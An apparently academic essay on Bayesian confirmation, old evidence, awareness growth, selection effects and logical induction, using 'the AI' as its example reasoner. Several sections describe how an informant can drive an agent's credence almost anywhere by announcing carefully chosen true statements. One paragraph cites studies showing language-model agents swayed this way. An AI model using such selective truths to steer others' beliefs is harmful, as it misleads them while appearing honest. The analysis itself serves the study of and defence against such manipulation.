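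One might use the credence in E that Einstein would have had if he hadn't known about Mercury. This works for a coin that someone has just tossed, because we know what credence she had before the toss. Glymour doubts that it works for Mercury, since there was no single moment when astronomers learned E. Le Verrier calculated the anomaly in the mid-nineteenth century, and Newcomb got a larger figure around 1890. Both used the first terms of an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the whole anomaly could have been a mathematical error. Doolittle removed that doubt only in 1912, with a different method. Even a well-chosen imaginary credence would not obviously explain a rise in Einstein's actual credence.

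### Learning that a theory entails a fact

*Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) proposes that Einstein's confidence in H rose because he learned that H entails E. The paper first considers Good's evolving probabilities, an approach on which an agent that discovers the entailment sets its credence in E given H to 1 and then makes its other credences coherent again. But Einstein was certain of E, so his credence in E given H was already 1, and the discovery would not have changed his credences.

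Garber therefore lets the agent conditionalize on the entailment itself. He compares his model to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem. Here they are H, E and X, where X is "H entails E". The model treats each as a single unit with no internal structure. Coherence then requires certainty about "X or not X", but it allows any credence in X, much as it does on Hacking's view if the agent hasn't yet ruled X in or out. Garber adds one constraint so that X behaves like an entailment:

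Cr(H and E and X) = Cr(H and X)

An agent that is sure of H, and sure that H entails E, must therefore be sure of E.

In his numerical example, the agent is certain of E and has these credences:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| H entails E | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H doesn't entail E | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The AI's credence in H is 0.4. If it learns that H entails E, only the top row remains, and its credence in H rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If it learns that H doesn't entail E, its credence in H falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The average of these two credences, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.4, the same as its current credence.

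Garber thinks that not knowing the smallest prime above a million should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has, and his model treats the two kinds of ignorance alike. But he proves only that credences like those in the table are possible. One can just as easily write a table in which learning X lowers the credence in H, so something else has to explain why learning X should have raised Einstein's credence in H.

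### When an explanation should raise confidence

Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983) starts from the fact that learning X raises the credence in H exactly when X is more likely if H is true than if H is false. Discovering that a theory implies a known fact doesn't always meet this condition. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value for the gravitational red shift, we should trust it less, because it probably implies everything and so contradicts itself.

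Newton's theory was different, because he expected it to explain the tides if it was true. Suppose he had a credence of 0.2 in his theory and a credence of 0.5 that it implied something definite about the tides, and regarded the two as independent. Suppose also that he thought it equally likely to be right or wrong about the tides. A true theory can't have a false implication, so all of his 0.1 credence that the theory was true and implied something about the tides belongs in the first row below.

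| What the theory implies about the tides | Credence | Later credence in the theory |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.25 | 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 |
| Something false | 0.25 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.1/0.50 = 0.2 |

Jeffrey proves that an agent who discovers that the theory implies the truth about the tides will always become more confident in it, provided two conditions hold. The agent must not already be certain that the theory implies nothing false about the tides, and learning that it implies something about them, whether true or false, must not make the agent less confident in it.

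Sprenger reports an objection by John Earman to the second condition. If an agent thinks a theory is as likely to get a known fact wrong as right, its credence in the theory must at least double when it finds that the theory gets the fact right, as happens in the table. A credence above 0.5 can't double, and it would be strange if old evidence could support only improbable theories. However, an agent that is 80 per cent confident of a theory shouldn't think the theory is as likely to get the tides wrong as right, so its credence needn't double.

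Sprenger's own objection is harder to answer. He points out that a theory that makes more predictions has more ways to be false, so discovering that it makes a definite prediction might well lower our credence in it. Definite predictions are a reason to work on a theory, but not necessarily to believe it. Earman offered two replacements for the condition, but Sprenger rejects both. One assumes that a theory is more credible if it entails E than if it entails neither E nor its negation, which is close to what the argument was meant to establish. The other requires the scientist to be certain from the start that the theory entails either E or its negation. Einstein wasn't certain of this, and even his published explanation was incomplete because he couldn't prove that his solution was the only one.

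Hartmann and Fitelson's conditions, from 2015, replace entailment with adequate explanation and bring in the theory's best rival. As Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, set them out, they concern the credence in H in four situations. These figures satisfy them:

| | The rival explains E | The rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| H explains E | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| H doesn't | 0.1 | 0.2 |

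Each figure in the top row must be higher than each figure in the bottom row, except that "both explain E" may tie with "neither does". Learning that H explains E therefore raises the credence in H, because an average of the top row is higher than an average of the bottom row. These conditions are plausible, but they too come close to assuming the conclusion.

Eva and Hartmann object that the conditions allow too much. Suppose the agent gives the top two situations credences of 0.5 and 0.2, and the bottom two 0.1 and 0.2. Its credence in H is then 0.56. If it learns that H explains E and the rival doesn't, its credence in H falls to 0.3, although this discovery ought to support H more than any other. They propose instead that old evidence supports a hypothesis when we become more confident that the hypothesis is the *only* explanation of it.

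Sprenger's solution uses the credences of an imaginary scientist who understands the theories but hasn't learned E. It has three conditions:

- If H is true and entails E, the scientist is certain of E.
- If H is false, it makes no difference to E whether H entails it. Suppose Steven has cancelled his ski trip and remarks that he would have bought a new jacket if he had gone. The remark tells us nothing about whether he will buy one now.
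- If H is true but doesn't entail E, then E isn't too likely. The exact limit depends on how strongly H and the entailment count against each other, and if they are independent, any credence in E below 1 will do.

Suppose the scientist has a credence of 0.2 in H and an independent credence of 0.3 that H entails E. She thinks E has a 10 per cent chance if H is false, and a 20 per cent chance if H is true but doesn't entail it. Learning E raises her credence in H from 0.20 to 0.52. If she then discovers that H entails E, it rises to 0.71, and if she discovers that it doesn't, her credence falls to 0.33.

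Pregel (2023) replies that this doesn't solve the dynamic problem. Einstein knew about Mercury's anomaly when he had his insight, so the task is to explain a rise in credences that already took E into account. This objection no longer applies if Einstein's actual credences matched those of the imaginary scientist after she learns E, because the rise from 0.52 to 0.71 would then be a rise in his own credences. But we have little reason to think they matched. Astronomers had worked on the anomaly for decades, and we can't say what physicists would have believed about gravity without that work.

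Kinney (2019), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, argues that when a theory explains a fact without entailing it, both proposals from 2015 are either unsound or poorly motivated, depending on the kind of explanation. Relativity and Mercury may therefore be an unusually easy case, because the figure can be deduced from the theory.

### Does the planet support the theory, or the calculation?

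Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects the whole approach. Physicists have nearly always said that Mercury's motion supports relativity, whereas on Garber's account a fact of logic supports it. Howson finds it bizarre that an entailment, which amounts to a truth of arithmetic, should support a theory about gravity. The calculation did make Einstein more confident, but a drug might have done so too without being evidence.

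He also objects that Garber's agent must be certain of "if A then B" whenever that is a tautology of its small language, yet is allowed to doubt that A entails B. Garber answers that the agent can be certain that a sentence is true without being certain that it is logically true.

Howson himself takes a probability to measure how plausible one claim makes another, whatever anyone already knows. Relativity predicts an extra advance of 43 arcseconds a century, and astronomers had measured 45, give or take 5. The older theory made such a figure extremely unlikely. The observation therefore strongly favours relativity, provided that relativity's initial probability wasn't negligible. To show why he needs that proviso, Howson uses the hypothesis that a coin gave exactly the results we saw in 100 tosses *and* the moon is mostly green cheese. The results don't support this hypothesis, even though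 it predicts them perfectly.

This is a good answer to the static problem, but it leaves open how confident Einstein should have been the day before his calculation, when relativity already made Mercury's motion just as likely as it did afterward but he didn't know it. Howson accepts that learning a mathematical truth can't confirm anything under the usual axioms, and considers this irrelevant to what supports relativity. He may be right, but the day before the calculation is what matters for an agent that changes its credences by thinking, and the agent needs a credence in X to deal with it.

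*The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* (Xu, 2025) examines the difficulties with imaginary credences and recommends giving up the idea that confirming a theory means raising its credence. This proposal, too, would leave the rise in Einstein's confidence without a norm.

Fleisher, in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, keeps that idea but holds that people store information in separate compartments for different tasks. For example, someone who can't name a country with three u's in its name may immediately agree that Uruguay has three. Fleisher gives each task its own credences and background knowledge. To evaluate relativity, Einstein uses a compartment that leaves out E. His credence in E there is below 1, so learning E can raise his credence in H, while he remains certain of E for other purposes, such as teaching. Fleisher requires every compartment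 to start from the same or similar standards for responding to evidence, because otherwise a thinker could reach any verdict by choosing a convenient compartment.

If Fleisher is right, an agent can satisfy the martingale condition in each compartment and still predict a change in its credence. With the figures for Sprenger's scientist, Einstein would begin his evaluation at 0.20. Within the compartment he uses for the evaluation, he would expect to end at 0.20 on average, because E might be false. But in other compartments he knows that E is true, so he can predict that he will end at 0.52. This predictable change isn't a mistake, because 0.20 was only the starting point of an exercise, not his considered opinion.

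### When the search fails

Discussions of old evidence dwell on successes like Einstein's, but an agent that might find an explanation might also fail to find one. Suppose a thinker has a credence of 0.20 in H. She gives herself a 30 per cent chance of finding an explanation of E in terms of H, which would raise her credence in H to 0.45. The martingale condition then determines c, her credence if she doesn't find one:

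0.20 = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × c

c = 0.065 / 0.70 = 0.093

If she stays at 0.20 after a failure, her expected later credence is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 0.275. She violates the condition because her credence rises when she finds an explanation but doesn't fall when a search fails. A bookmaker who knows her habits can make a sure profit of 0.075 for every 1 at stake.

A failed search should lower her credence in H even though she may have missed the explanation, which the calculation already allows for. Suppose her credence that H explains E is 0.40, and her search has a three in four chance of finding the explanation if there is one. That gives the 30 per cent chance of success. If she could prove that H doesn't explain E, her credence in H should fall to 0.033. The failed search lowers it only to 0.093, because there is still a one in seven chance that H explains E and she missed it.

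A less thorough search should change her credence less. If a quick look would find the explanation only one time in ten, one failure should lower her credence from 0.20 to 0.19. Ten independent quick looks that all fail should lower it to 0.11, but it will stay at 0.20 if she ignores each drop because it is small.

Failing to find an explanation shouldn't always lower the credence in H. If finding the explanation is as likely when H is false as when it is true, neither success nor failure should change the credence in H. Finding that Jeffrey's acupuncture theory implies the red shift should lower our credence in the theory, so failing to find this should raise it slightly. Garber mentions a scientist who designs H to account for E. She knows from the start that it does, so she has nothing to search for, and her initial credence in H should already reflect the fit.

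### Hypotheses that come to mind for the first time

The thinker in that example already had a credence in H, but Einstein had no credence in general relativity before he formulated it. The martingale condition therefore can't be applied to a new hypothesis, because there is no present credence to compare with a later one. Treating the missing credence as 0 would be a mistake, because conditionalization can never raise a credence of 0.

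The condition still applies to the older hypotheses, but some of their credence usually shifts to a new one. Suppose Fletcher has two suspects, Fred and the butler, and then it occurs to her that the gardener could have done it.

She can prepare for this with a *catch-all*, a hypothesis that covers everything she hasn't thought of. She might have credences of 0.60 in Fred, 0.30 in the butler and 0.10 in "someone else". If she then thinks of the gardener, the credence she gives him comes out of the 0.10, and her credences in Fred and the butler don't change. If she handles every new suspect this way, she can foresee thinking of one without foreseeing any change in her credence that Fred did it.

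A catch-all is hard to use with evidence. To update on a footprint, Fletcher has to say how likely it would be if someone she hasn't thought of were guilty. Glymour raises this problem for relativity, where a physicist would need the probability of Mercury's motion given some theory that nobody has invented. He also shows that leaving the catch-all out of the calculation produces incoherence. Suppose the footprint has a probability of 0.1 if Fred did it, 0.2 if the butler did, and 1 if the gardener did, and that Fletcher has moved 0.05 of her credence from the catch-all to the gardener. If she divides by the total for Fred and the butler alone, which is 0.12, her new credences are 0.50 in Fred, 0.50 in the butler and 0.42 in the gardener, which add up to 1.42.

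The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a different rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, in 2013. When a new possibility comes to mind, the agent keeps the ratios between its old credences. If Fletcher has no catch-all, her credences might be 2/3 in Fred and 1/3 in the butler. If she gives the gardener 1/4, Fred drops to 1/2 and the butler to 1/4, so Fred is still twice as likely as the butler. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the gardener should get.

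Without a catch-all, this rule makes some changes predictable. Suppose Fletcher knows from experience that in four cases out of ten she thinks of a new suspect, to whom she gives a quarter of her credence. Her expected later credence in Fred is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2, or 0.60, which is below her present 0.67. To meet the martingale condition she must lower Fred to 0.60 now and, by the same calculation, the butler to 0.30. That leaves 0.10 for someone she hasn't thought of, so the condition determines the size of the catch-all. If she then searches for other suspects and none comes to mind, her credence in Fred should return to 0.67.

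Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that rationality doesn't always require an agent to keep the old ratios. In one of their examples, you see your partner, who said she would be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't merely good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. The suggestion should make an affair less likely relative to mere friendship, because it explains the visit without an affair.

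If they are right, a new idea can change the balance between old hypotheses in a way the agent couldn't have calculated without already having the idea. The agent may still be able to foresee a general tendency. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Steele and Stefánsson note that people seem to learn in which situations they are likely to have overlooked something. After thirty cases, Fletcher may know that her first suspect usually looks less guilty once she has thought for longer, so she should start with a lower credence. On her first case she has no such record, and if she also has no opinion about how a new idea would affect her credence in Fred, the condition can't require her to change that credence in advance.

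## How the choice of what to think about moves credence

An agent can respond correctly to every fact it proves and still reach almost any credence, depending on which facts it proves. Suppose someone wants to convince the AI that 1,000,001 is prime, and the AI can rely on him to state only theorems. He computes a distant digit of π and finds that it is odd. Without showing his working, he tells the AI that if 1,000,001 isn't prime, then that digit is odd. This is true because the digit is odd either way. But the AI thinks the digit is as likely to be even as odd. The statement therefore rules out half of the ways the number could fail to be prime and none of the ways it could be prime, which doubles the odds that it is prime.

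He does the same with nine more digits, saying "even" where the digit is even. After ten true statements, the AI's credence that its number is prime has risen from 0.072 to about 0.99.

### Halving the odds with a theorem

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematics of reasoning agents, proved that a very broad class of agents is open to this kind of manipulation. His *An Untrollable Mathematician* explains that someone who chooses the order in which such an agent learns theorems can push its credences up or down as far and as often as they like. The result covers any agent whose credences can be calculated by a computer program, respect the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and are never 0 for a theorem.

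The simplest proof is mainly the work of Scott Garrabrant, the first author of *Logical Induction*. Let x be any claim in which the agent's credence is neither 0 nor 1. The proof first shows that there is some theorem t in which the agent's credence given x is at most 1/2. Otherwise, its credence given x would be above 1/2 for every theorem, and therefore below 1/2 for every sentence that the axioms refute. A program could then separate all the theorems from all the refutable sentences by looking up the agent's credences, but logicians have proved that no program can do this. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, no computable probabilities agree with every consequence of a sound theory.

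Since t is a theorem, "x implies t" is a theorem too. When the agent learns it and conditionalizes, it keeps only the possibilities in which "x implies t" is true:

Cr(x and "x implies t") = Cr(x and t) = Cr(x) × Cr(t given x)

Cr(not x and "x implies t") = Cr(not x)

The first quantity is at most half of Cr(x), and the second is all of Cr(not x), so the odds on x fall by at least half. The agent's new credences still meet the three conditions, so another theorem will halve the odds again. Ten such theorems take even odds to 1 to 1,024 or lower. Theorems of the form "not x implies t" push the odds back up, and this can go on until someone proves or refutes x.

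Each step in the deliberation is reasonable on its own. For example, the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident of the axiom.

The AI could undo the trick with π by calculating the digits. Once it knew that a digit was odd, it would learn nothing more from the statement linking that digit to its number, and the odds would return to where they were. But however much it calculates, there will always be theorems that it hasn't reached and considers unlikely.

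Demski showed that if the axioms neither prove nor refute x, the manipulator only has to go through all the theorems in turn and announce that x implies each one. His main worry, and the one that matters for pure deliberation, was that an agent's own theorem-proving routine might happen to do something similar without anyone trying to mislead it.

### What the agent's expectation leaves out

The manipulated agent meets the martingale condition at every step. Suppose it has a credence of 0.5 in x and an independent credence of 0.5 that some digit is odd. It considers whether "x implies that the digit is odd" is true. The implication has a 3/4 chance of being true, and learning this would lower the agent's credence in x to 1/3. The implication has a 1/4 chance of being false, and learning this would raise the credence to 1, because the implication is false only if x is true and the digit is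 even. The expected later credence is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.5.

The agent's credence in x never rises to 1, because the informant works out the digit before choosing what to say. The agent's expectation accounts for whether his statement is true, but not for how he chose it. An agent that knows his method should conditionalize on the fact that he made the statement. He says "x implies that the digit is odd" whenever the digit is odd, whether or not x is true. Hearing it is therefore no evidence about x, and the agent's credence in x should stay at 0.5.

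Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* examines when the two ways of updating agree. The two ways agree if the agent is equally likely to be told the fact in every possibility in which it is true, which statisticians call *coarsening at random*. The informant violates this condition. If x is false and the digit is even, "x implies that the digit is odd" is true, but he says something else. An AI that divides its number by the primes in order satisfies the condition, because it was going to try 7 whatever the result. It can therefore safely conditionalize on "7 does not divide 1,000,001".

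Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition rarely holds. In one puzzle they discuss, two of three prisoners will be executed, and one prisoner asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. Whichever name he hears, conditionalizing on that man's execution lowers his credence that he will die himself from 2/3 to 1/2. He can foresee this drop before the jailer answers, so he violates the martingale condition. If he assumes that the jailer picks at random when both of the others will die, his credence should stay at 2/3.

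The same problem arises with arguments. Suppose your credence in a claim A is 1/2, and a searcher examines ten considerations that bear on it. Each one independently has a 2/3 chance of favouring A if A is true, and a 1/3 chance if A is false. He reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth favour A. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* uses a coin with the same probabilities to argue that such a report could justify almost any credence, depending on how the speaker chose what to report.

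| What the searcher reports | Your credence in A should be |
|---|---|
| The results for the fourth, sixth and ninth, whatever they are | 0.89 |
| Three favourable results, picked at random, if he has that many | 0.59 |
| Every favourable result | 0.06 |

In the last case, his silence about the other seven tells you that they all count against A.

A listener who takes three favourable reports at face value will raise her credence from 0.5 to 0.89. If the searcher follows the middle rule, this will happen about 85 per cent of the time. But under the martingale condition, a credence that starts at 0.5 has at most a 56 per cent chance of ever reaching 0.89. A listener who knows how often the searcher finds three favourable arguments can therefore see in advance that taking his reports at face value is a mistake. If she allows for his rule, her credence moves to 0.59 when he produces three arguments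 and to 0.01 when he can't. Weighted by how often each happens, these average 0.5.

Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing any argument one dislikes because the evidence was selected. Someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to infer from a one-sided case against it that her side has others, so she has to give the unwelcome facts their full weight.

### A prior over announcements

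Sam Eisenstat found a set of initial credences that avoids unlimited manipulation by including the order in which the agent learns things. The construction described in *An Untrollable Mathematician* gives every sentence a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1. It then repeatedly draws sentences at random according to those weights, throwing back any that contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone.

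The agent treats the resulting list as the order in which it will hear truths announced. Its credence in a sentence is the chance that the sentence appears anywhere on the list. When it hears S as the fifth announcement, it conditionalizes on "S is fifth on the list", which is more specific than "S is true".

Garrabrant's trick still works on this agent, but less well. Suppose that x, ten theorems and the negations of all eleven have equal weights, and that nothing else bears on x. The agent starts at 0.5 and hears that x implies each of the ten theorems. After that, x will get onto the list only if it comes up before its own negation and before the negation of any of the theorems. The chance of that is about 1 in 11, whereas an agent that conditionalized on the ten implications alone would lower its credence in x to 1 in 1,025.

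More implications would lower the agent's credence in x further, but while x is unsettled, the credence can't fall below the weight of x, because x could be the next sentence on the list. The credence also can't rise above 1 minus the weight of x's negation, because the negation could be next.

The credences also converge. If the announcements eventually decide a sentence, its credence goes to 0 or 1. For a sentence S that they never decide, Eisenstat's argument uses a finite set of undecided sentences, large enough that S or its negation will almost certainly be drawn before any undecided sentence outside the set. These sentences have only finitely many combinations of truth values, so at some point the announcements will have ruled out every combination they ever will. After that, they can hardly affect the credence in S. The final credences depend on which sentences are announced but not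 on their order, and they are coherent with the axioms if every theorem of arithmetic is eventually announced.

For most sentences, however, the bounds are weak. The weights sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. For every other sentence, the bounds allow a credence to fall below 0.01 while the question is still open. The guarantee that credences eventually settle is little help to an agent that has to act before they do.

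Eisenstat's agent also can't learn that someone is being selective. It expects every new announcement to come from the same fixed weights, even after a thousand announcements that all favoured one side. Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to let the agent learn patterns. It adds programs that act as candidate rules for what may appear on the list, and discards any rule that the announcements so far have broken. Appel then noticed that a rule can end up forbidding both a sentence and its negation. The agent may therefore become nearly sure that a rule which has always held will fail one day. (The other main response, logical induction, gives up conditionalizing on proofs, as Garrabrant and colleagues do.)

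Demski argued in 2020 that there is no fully general solution for an agent with finite computing power. To interpret a statement, a listener has to consider why the speaker made it, which can depend on everything the speaker will say later. If the speaker might be working through all the theorems of arithmetic, the listener has to know whether a given sentence conflicts with any of them, and no program can determine that for every sentence. *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply from 2023, gives an everyday example with two camps of news sources. Whichever camp persuades us will make its own sources look reliable and the other camp's look unreliable, so we can't first establish whom to trust and then read the news.

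These results rule out a perfect method, but an agent can often account for a particular kind of selection that it knows about. Even partial knowledge of how the facts were selected may let it do better than ignoring the selection, and *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes update rules for such cases.

### Selecting one's own thoughts

A thinker chooses what to think about next, so it should take into account how it came to have a thought as well as whether the thought is true. If an AI looks only for reasons to believe A and finds three, its evidence is that it searched for such reasons and found three. This supports A only if finding three was more likely if A is true than if A is false. Finding none should count against A.

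Salow, in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, argues that this makes it impossible to knowingly bias one's own evidence. He compares the thinker to a juror who has heard only the prosecution. She knew that the prosecutor would present only incriminating facts, so facts no more damning than she expected shouldn't make her more confident of guilt. She should become more confident if the defence then turns out weaker than she expected.

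One can't be sure of getting round this by continuing until one gets the desired result. Salow considers someone who knows that a coin is either fair or biased towards heads, and who tosses it until heads are ahead. Heads will eventually be ahead, but that needn't be evidence that the coin is biased. If the biased coin lands heads two times in three, a single head on the first toss favours bias by 4 to 3, but 50 heads and 49 tails favour fairness by about 240 to 1. Likewise, an AI that keeps thinking until its reasons for A outnumber its reasons against A has to consider how long that took.

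Salow leaves open whether his conclusion extends to thinking that yields no new evidence. It does on Hacking's approach, provided the agent has credences about what its search will find.

It is much harder to allow for selection that one hasn't noticed. Kevin Dorst's *ideological bayesians* describes a professor's critics, who always notice when one of his comments is aggressive and otherwise attend only to whether it is insightful. Their credence that a comment is aggressive therefore either goes to 1 or stays at 0.5. On average it drifts upward, as it does for Zollman and Dorst's woman with the coin, though the critics conditionalize only on truths. They could correct this by noticing that they had turned to the question of insight, since they do so only when the comment isn't aggressive. But as Dorst points out, people can rarely observe their own habits of attention in such detail.

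Language models may have the same difficulty. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) finds that a model's initial belief shapes the reasons it generates. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, find that models often accept unsupported claims after others show them selected fragments that are all true. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, report that even the order of the evidence can affect models' credences.

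In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that a predictable drift in credence is sometimes rational, even when someone is only searching their own mind. In his example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether the gaps in a string of letters, such as P?A?ET, can be filled to make a word. There is an even chance that a word exists, and if one does, she has an even chance of finding it. If she finds it, her credence that there is a word goes to 1. If she doesn't, the standard calculation gives 1/3, and the average weighted by probability is 0.5.

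But Haley may also be sensitive to hints that a string looks like a word. Dorst supposes that her credence should be 2/3 when there is a word she has missed and 1/3 when there is no word, but she can't be sure whether the hints support 2/3 or 1/3. Her expected later credence is then 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.58, so she can predict that her credence will tend to rise from 1/2. Yet her expected Brier score is 0.083, half the 0.167 she would get if she always moved to 1/3 after a failed search.

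If Dorst is right, Haley shouldn't ignore the hints to remove the drift, even though she can use them only in part. An AI that looks for reasons on one side and then counts them as if it had looked on both doesn't have this excuse, because it could account for how it searched.

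## Two formal models of credence under limited computation

Predicting the result of deliberation can take longer than deliberating. The exact martingale condition still forbids every change of credence that the agent's own probabilities imply on average, however long the agent would need to calculate that average. Two research programmes have looked for a weaker requirement that a thinker with limited time could meet. The first treats credences as prices and requires that nobody can keep making money from them using a modest amount of computation. The second concerns an algorithm that estimates a quantity from arguments, and requires that the algorithm can't predict its own errors.

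### Credences as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner that sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language and revises its prices every day. The price is the reasoner's credence. If it prices a sentence at 0.40, anyone can buy a share in that sentence from it, or sell one to it, for 40 cents. The share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem-prover publishes a growing list of theorems. The list for day n might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

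A *trader* is a program that bets against the reasoner. On day n it has access to all prices up to and including that day's, and it must produce its orders in a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n³. (Computer scientists conventionally treat polynomial time as the limit of what is feasible.) A *plausible world* is an assignment of true or false to every sentence that respects the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" and agrees with the list of theorems. Plausible worlds closely resemble Hacking's personally possible ones. The trader's holdings have a value in each plausible world. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower limit but no upper limit. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no trader exploits.

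Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem-prover proves the sentence on day 100, the trader has never risked more than $50. From then on it gains 50 cents a day indefinitely, so this reasoner isn't a logical inductor.

A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the axioms imply "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. If a share of A costs 20 cents and a share of B costs 30, a trader can buy ten of each for $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

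The lower limit excludes traders that keep raising the stakes. A trader might buy 10 shares and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100, then with 1,000, and so on. But its possible losses grow without limit, so it doesn't count as exploiting the reasoner.

This standard is weaker than the traditional Dutch book standard, under which a bookmaker can show that a reasoner is incoherent by using a single logical fact the reasoner doesn't know. For example, if an AI doesn't know that 1,000,001 is divisible by 101, anyone who has done the division can sell it a bet that is bound to lose. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) follows Ellery Eells in rejecting the traditional standard as implausibly strong. The logical induction criterion allows any finite number of such losses.

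### Prices that no quick trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm considers more traders from a list of all the polynomial-time traders. It makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, and scales down any order that could push a copy's losses beyond its budget. It then combines the copies into one trader, giving the kth trader's copy with a budget of b dollars a weight of 1/2^(k+b). Finally, it sets the day's credences to prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

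If any polynomial-time trader could exploit these prices, the combined trader would exploit them too, because it gets a fixed fraction of that trader's winnings. The other copies can lose at most $2 in total after weighting, which is too little to cancel an unlimited gain. But the algorithm sets the prices so that the combined trader gains almost nothing, so no polynomial-time trader can exploit them.

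Suitable prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. Consider a sentence that is true if and only if its own price today is below 0.50. Without the continuity rule, a trader could buy at every price below 0.50 and sell at every other price, so it would trade at any price. If a trader's orders vary continuously and it buys at one price and sells at another, it must do neither at some price in between. For a series of such sentences, a logical inductor's price approaches 0.50 so closely that no quick trader can determine which side of 0.50 it is on.

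A logical inductor's traders force its prices to reflect patterns among theorems. If a program can write out a sequence of sentences S₁, S₂, S₃, … in polynomial time, and all of them are theorems, then the inductor's price for Sₙ on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the theorem-prover won't reach Sₙ until much later. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a share when the price of Sₙ was below, say, 0.95, wait for the proof and collect at least 5 cents.

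Now let Sₙ be the claim that the digit of π in position 2ⁿ is a 7. As far as anyone knows, calculating this digit takes too long for a polynomial-time trader. If no such trader can predict the digit better than by using the overall frequency of sevens, the inductor's price approaches 0.10. Hacking's norm allows any starting credence here, but logical induction gives a reason to start from the frequency.

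Primes are different, because trial division is quick by this standard. On day n a trader has time to test whether n is prime, so as n grows, the inductor's credence in the right answer approaches 1 instead of staying at the share of primes among numbers of that size. The AI's first credence of 0.072 is that share for numbers near 1,000,001. Because the result is about the limit, it doesn't guarantee anything about 1,000,001 or any other particular number.

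### What an inductor expects of its later credences

A program computes a logical inductor's prices, so arithmetical sentences can describe those prices, and the inductor has credences in these sentences too. Its expectation of its own later price for Sₙ is the average of its prices for the n sentences "the later price is above 0", "the later price is above 1/n", "the later price is above 2/n" and so on. If n is 10 and the later price will be 0.6, six of the ten sentences are true, so an inductor that priced the true sentences at 1 and the false ones at 0 would have an expectation of 0.6.

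Let f be a rule that picks a later day for each n, such as f(n) = 2ⁿ. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call *no expected net update* is:

Credence in Sₙ on day n ≈ expected value, on day n, of the credence in Sₙ on day f(n)

The sign ≈ means the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. The relation is an approximate martingale condition for an agent that changes its credences by proving and calculating. A related theorem, *expected future expectations*, extends the condition from sentences to any quantity between 0 and 1 that the axioms determine, such as the output of a long computation.

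To see why the theorem holds, suppose that on infinitely many days n the price of Sₙ is 0.10 while the inductor expects it to be 0.15 on day f(n). A trader can buy a share in Sₙ for 0.10 and sell, for 0.15, a ticket that pays the price of Sₙ on day f(n). On that day the share and the ticket cost almost the same, because a logical inductor's expectation of its own current price approaches the true price. The trader then sells the share, buys back the ticket and keeps about 5 cents, whether the price of Sₙ has risen or fallen.

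The trader limits its risk by holding only one such pair at a time, and makes an unlimited profit by repeating the trade forever. (A bookmaker used the same pair of trades against the AI that resists bad news.) The trader must recognise on day f(n) that its trade is due, so the theorem covers only rules that allow f(n) to be calculated in time polynomial in f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues derive the result from a more general one: if an inductor is always going to close a gap between prices later, it learns to close that gap in advance.

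The coin-tosser showed that an agent can expect no change in its credence and still think badly. The *self-trust* theorem comes closer to the reflection principle. Roughly, the inductor's present credence in Sₙ, given that its credence in Sₙ on day f(n) will be above p, is at least about p. The coin-tosser fails this test, just as it fails reflection. A companion theorem can be used to derive an upper limit as well. For example, the inductor's present credence, given that its later credence will be between 0.6 and 0.7, is approximately in that range too, as long as the condition doesn't become vanishingly unlikely.

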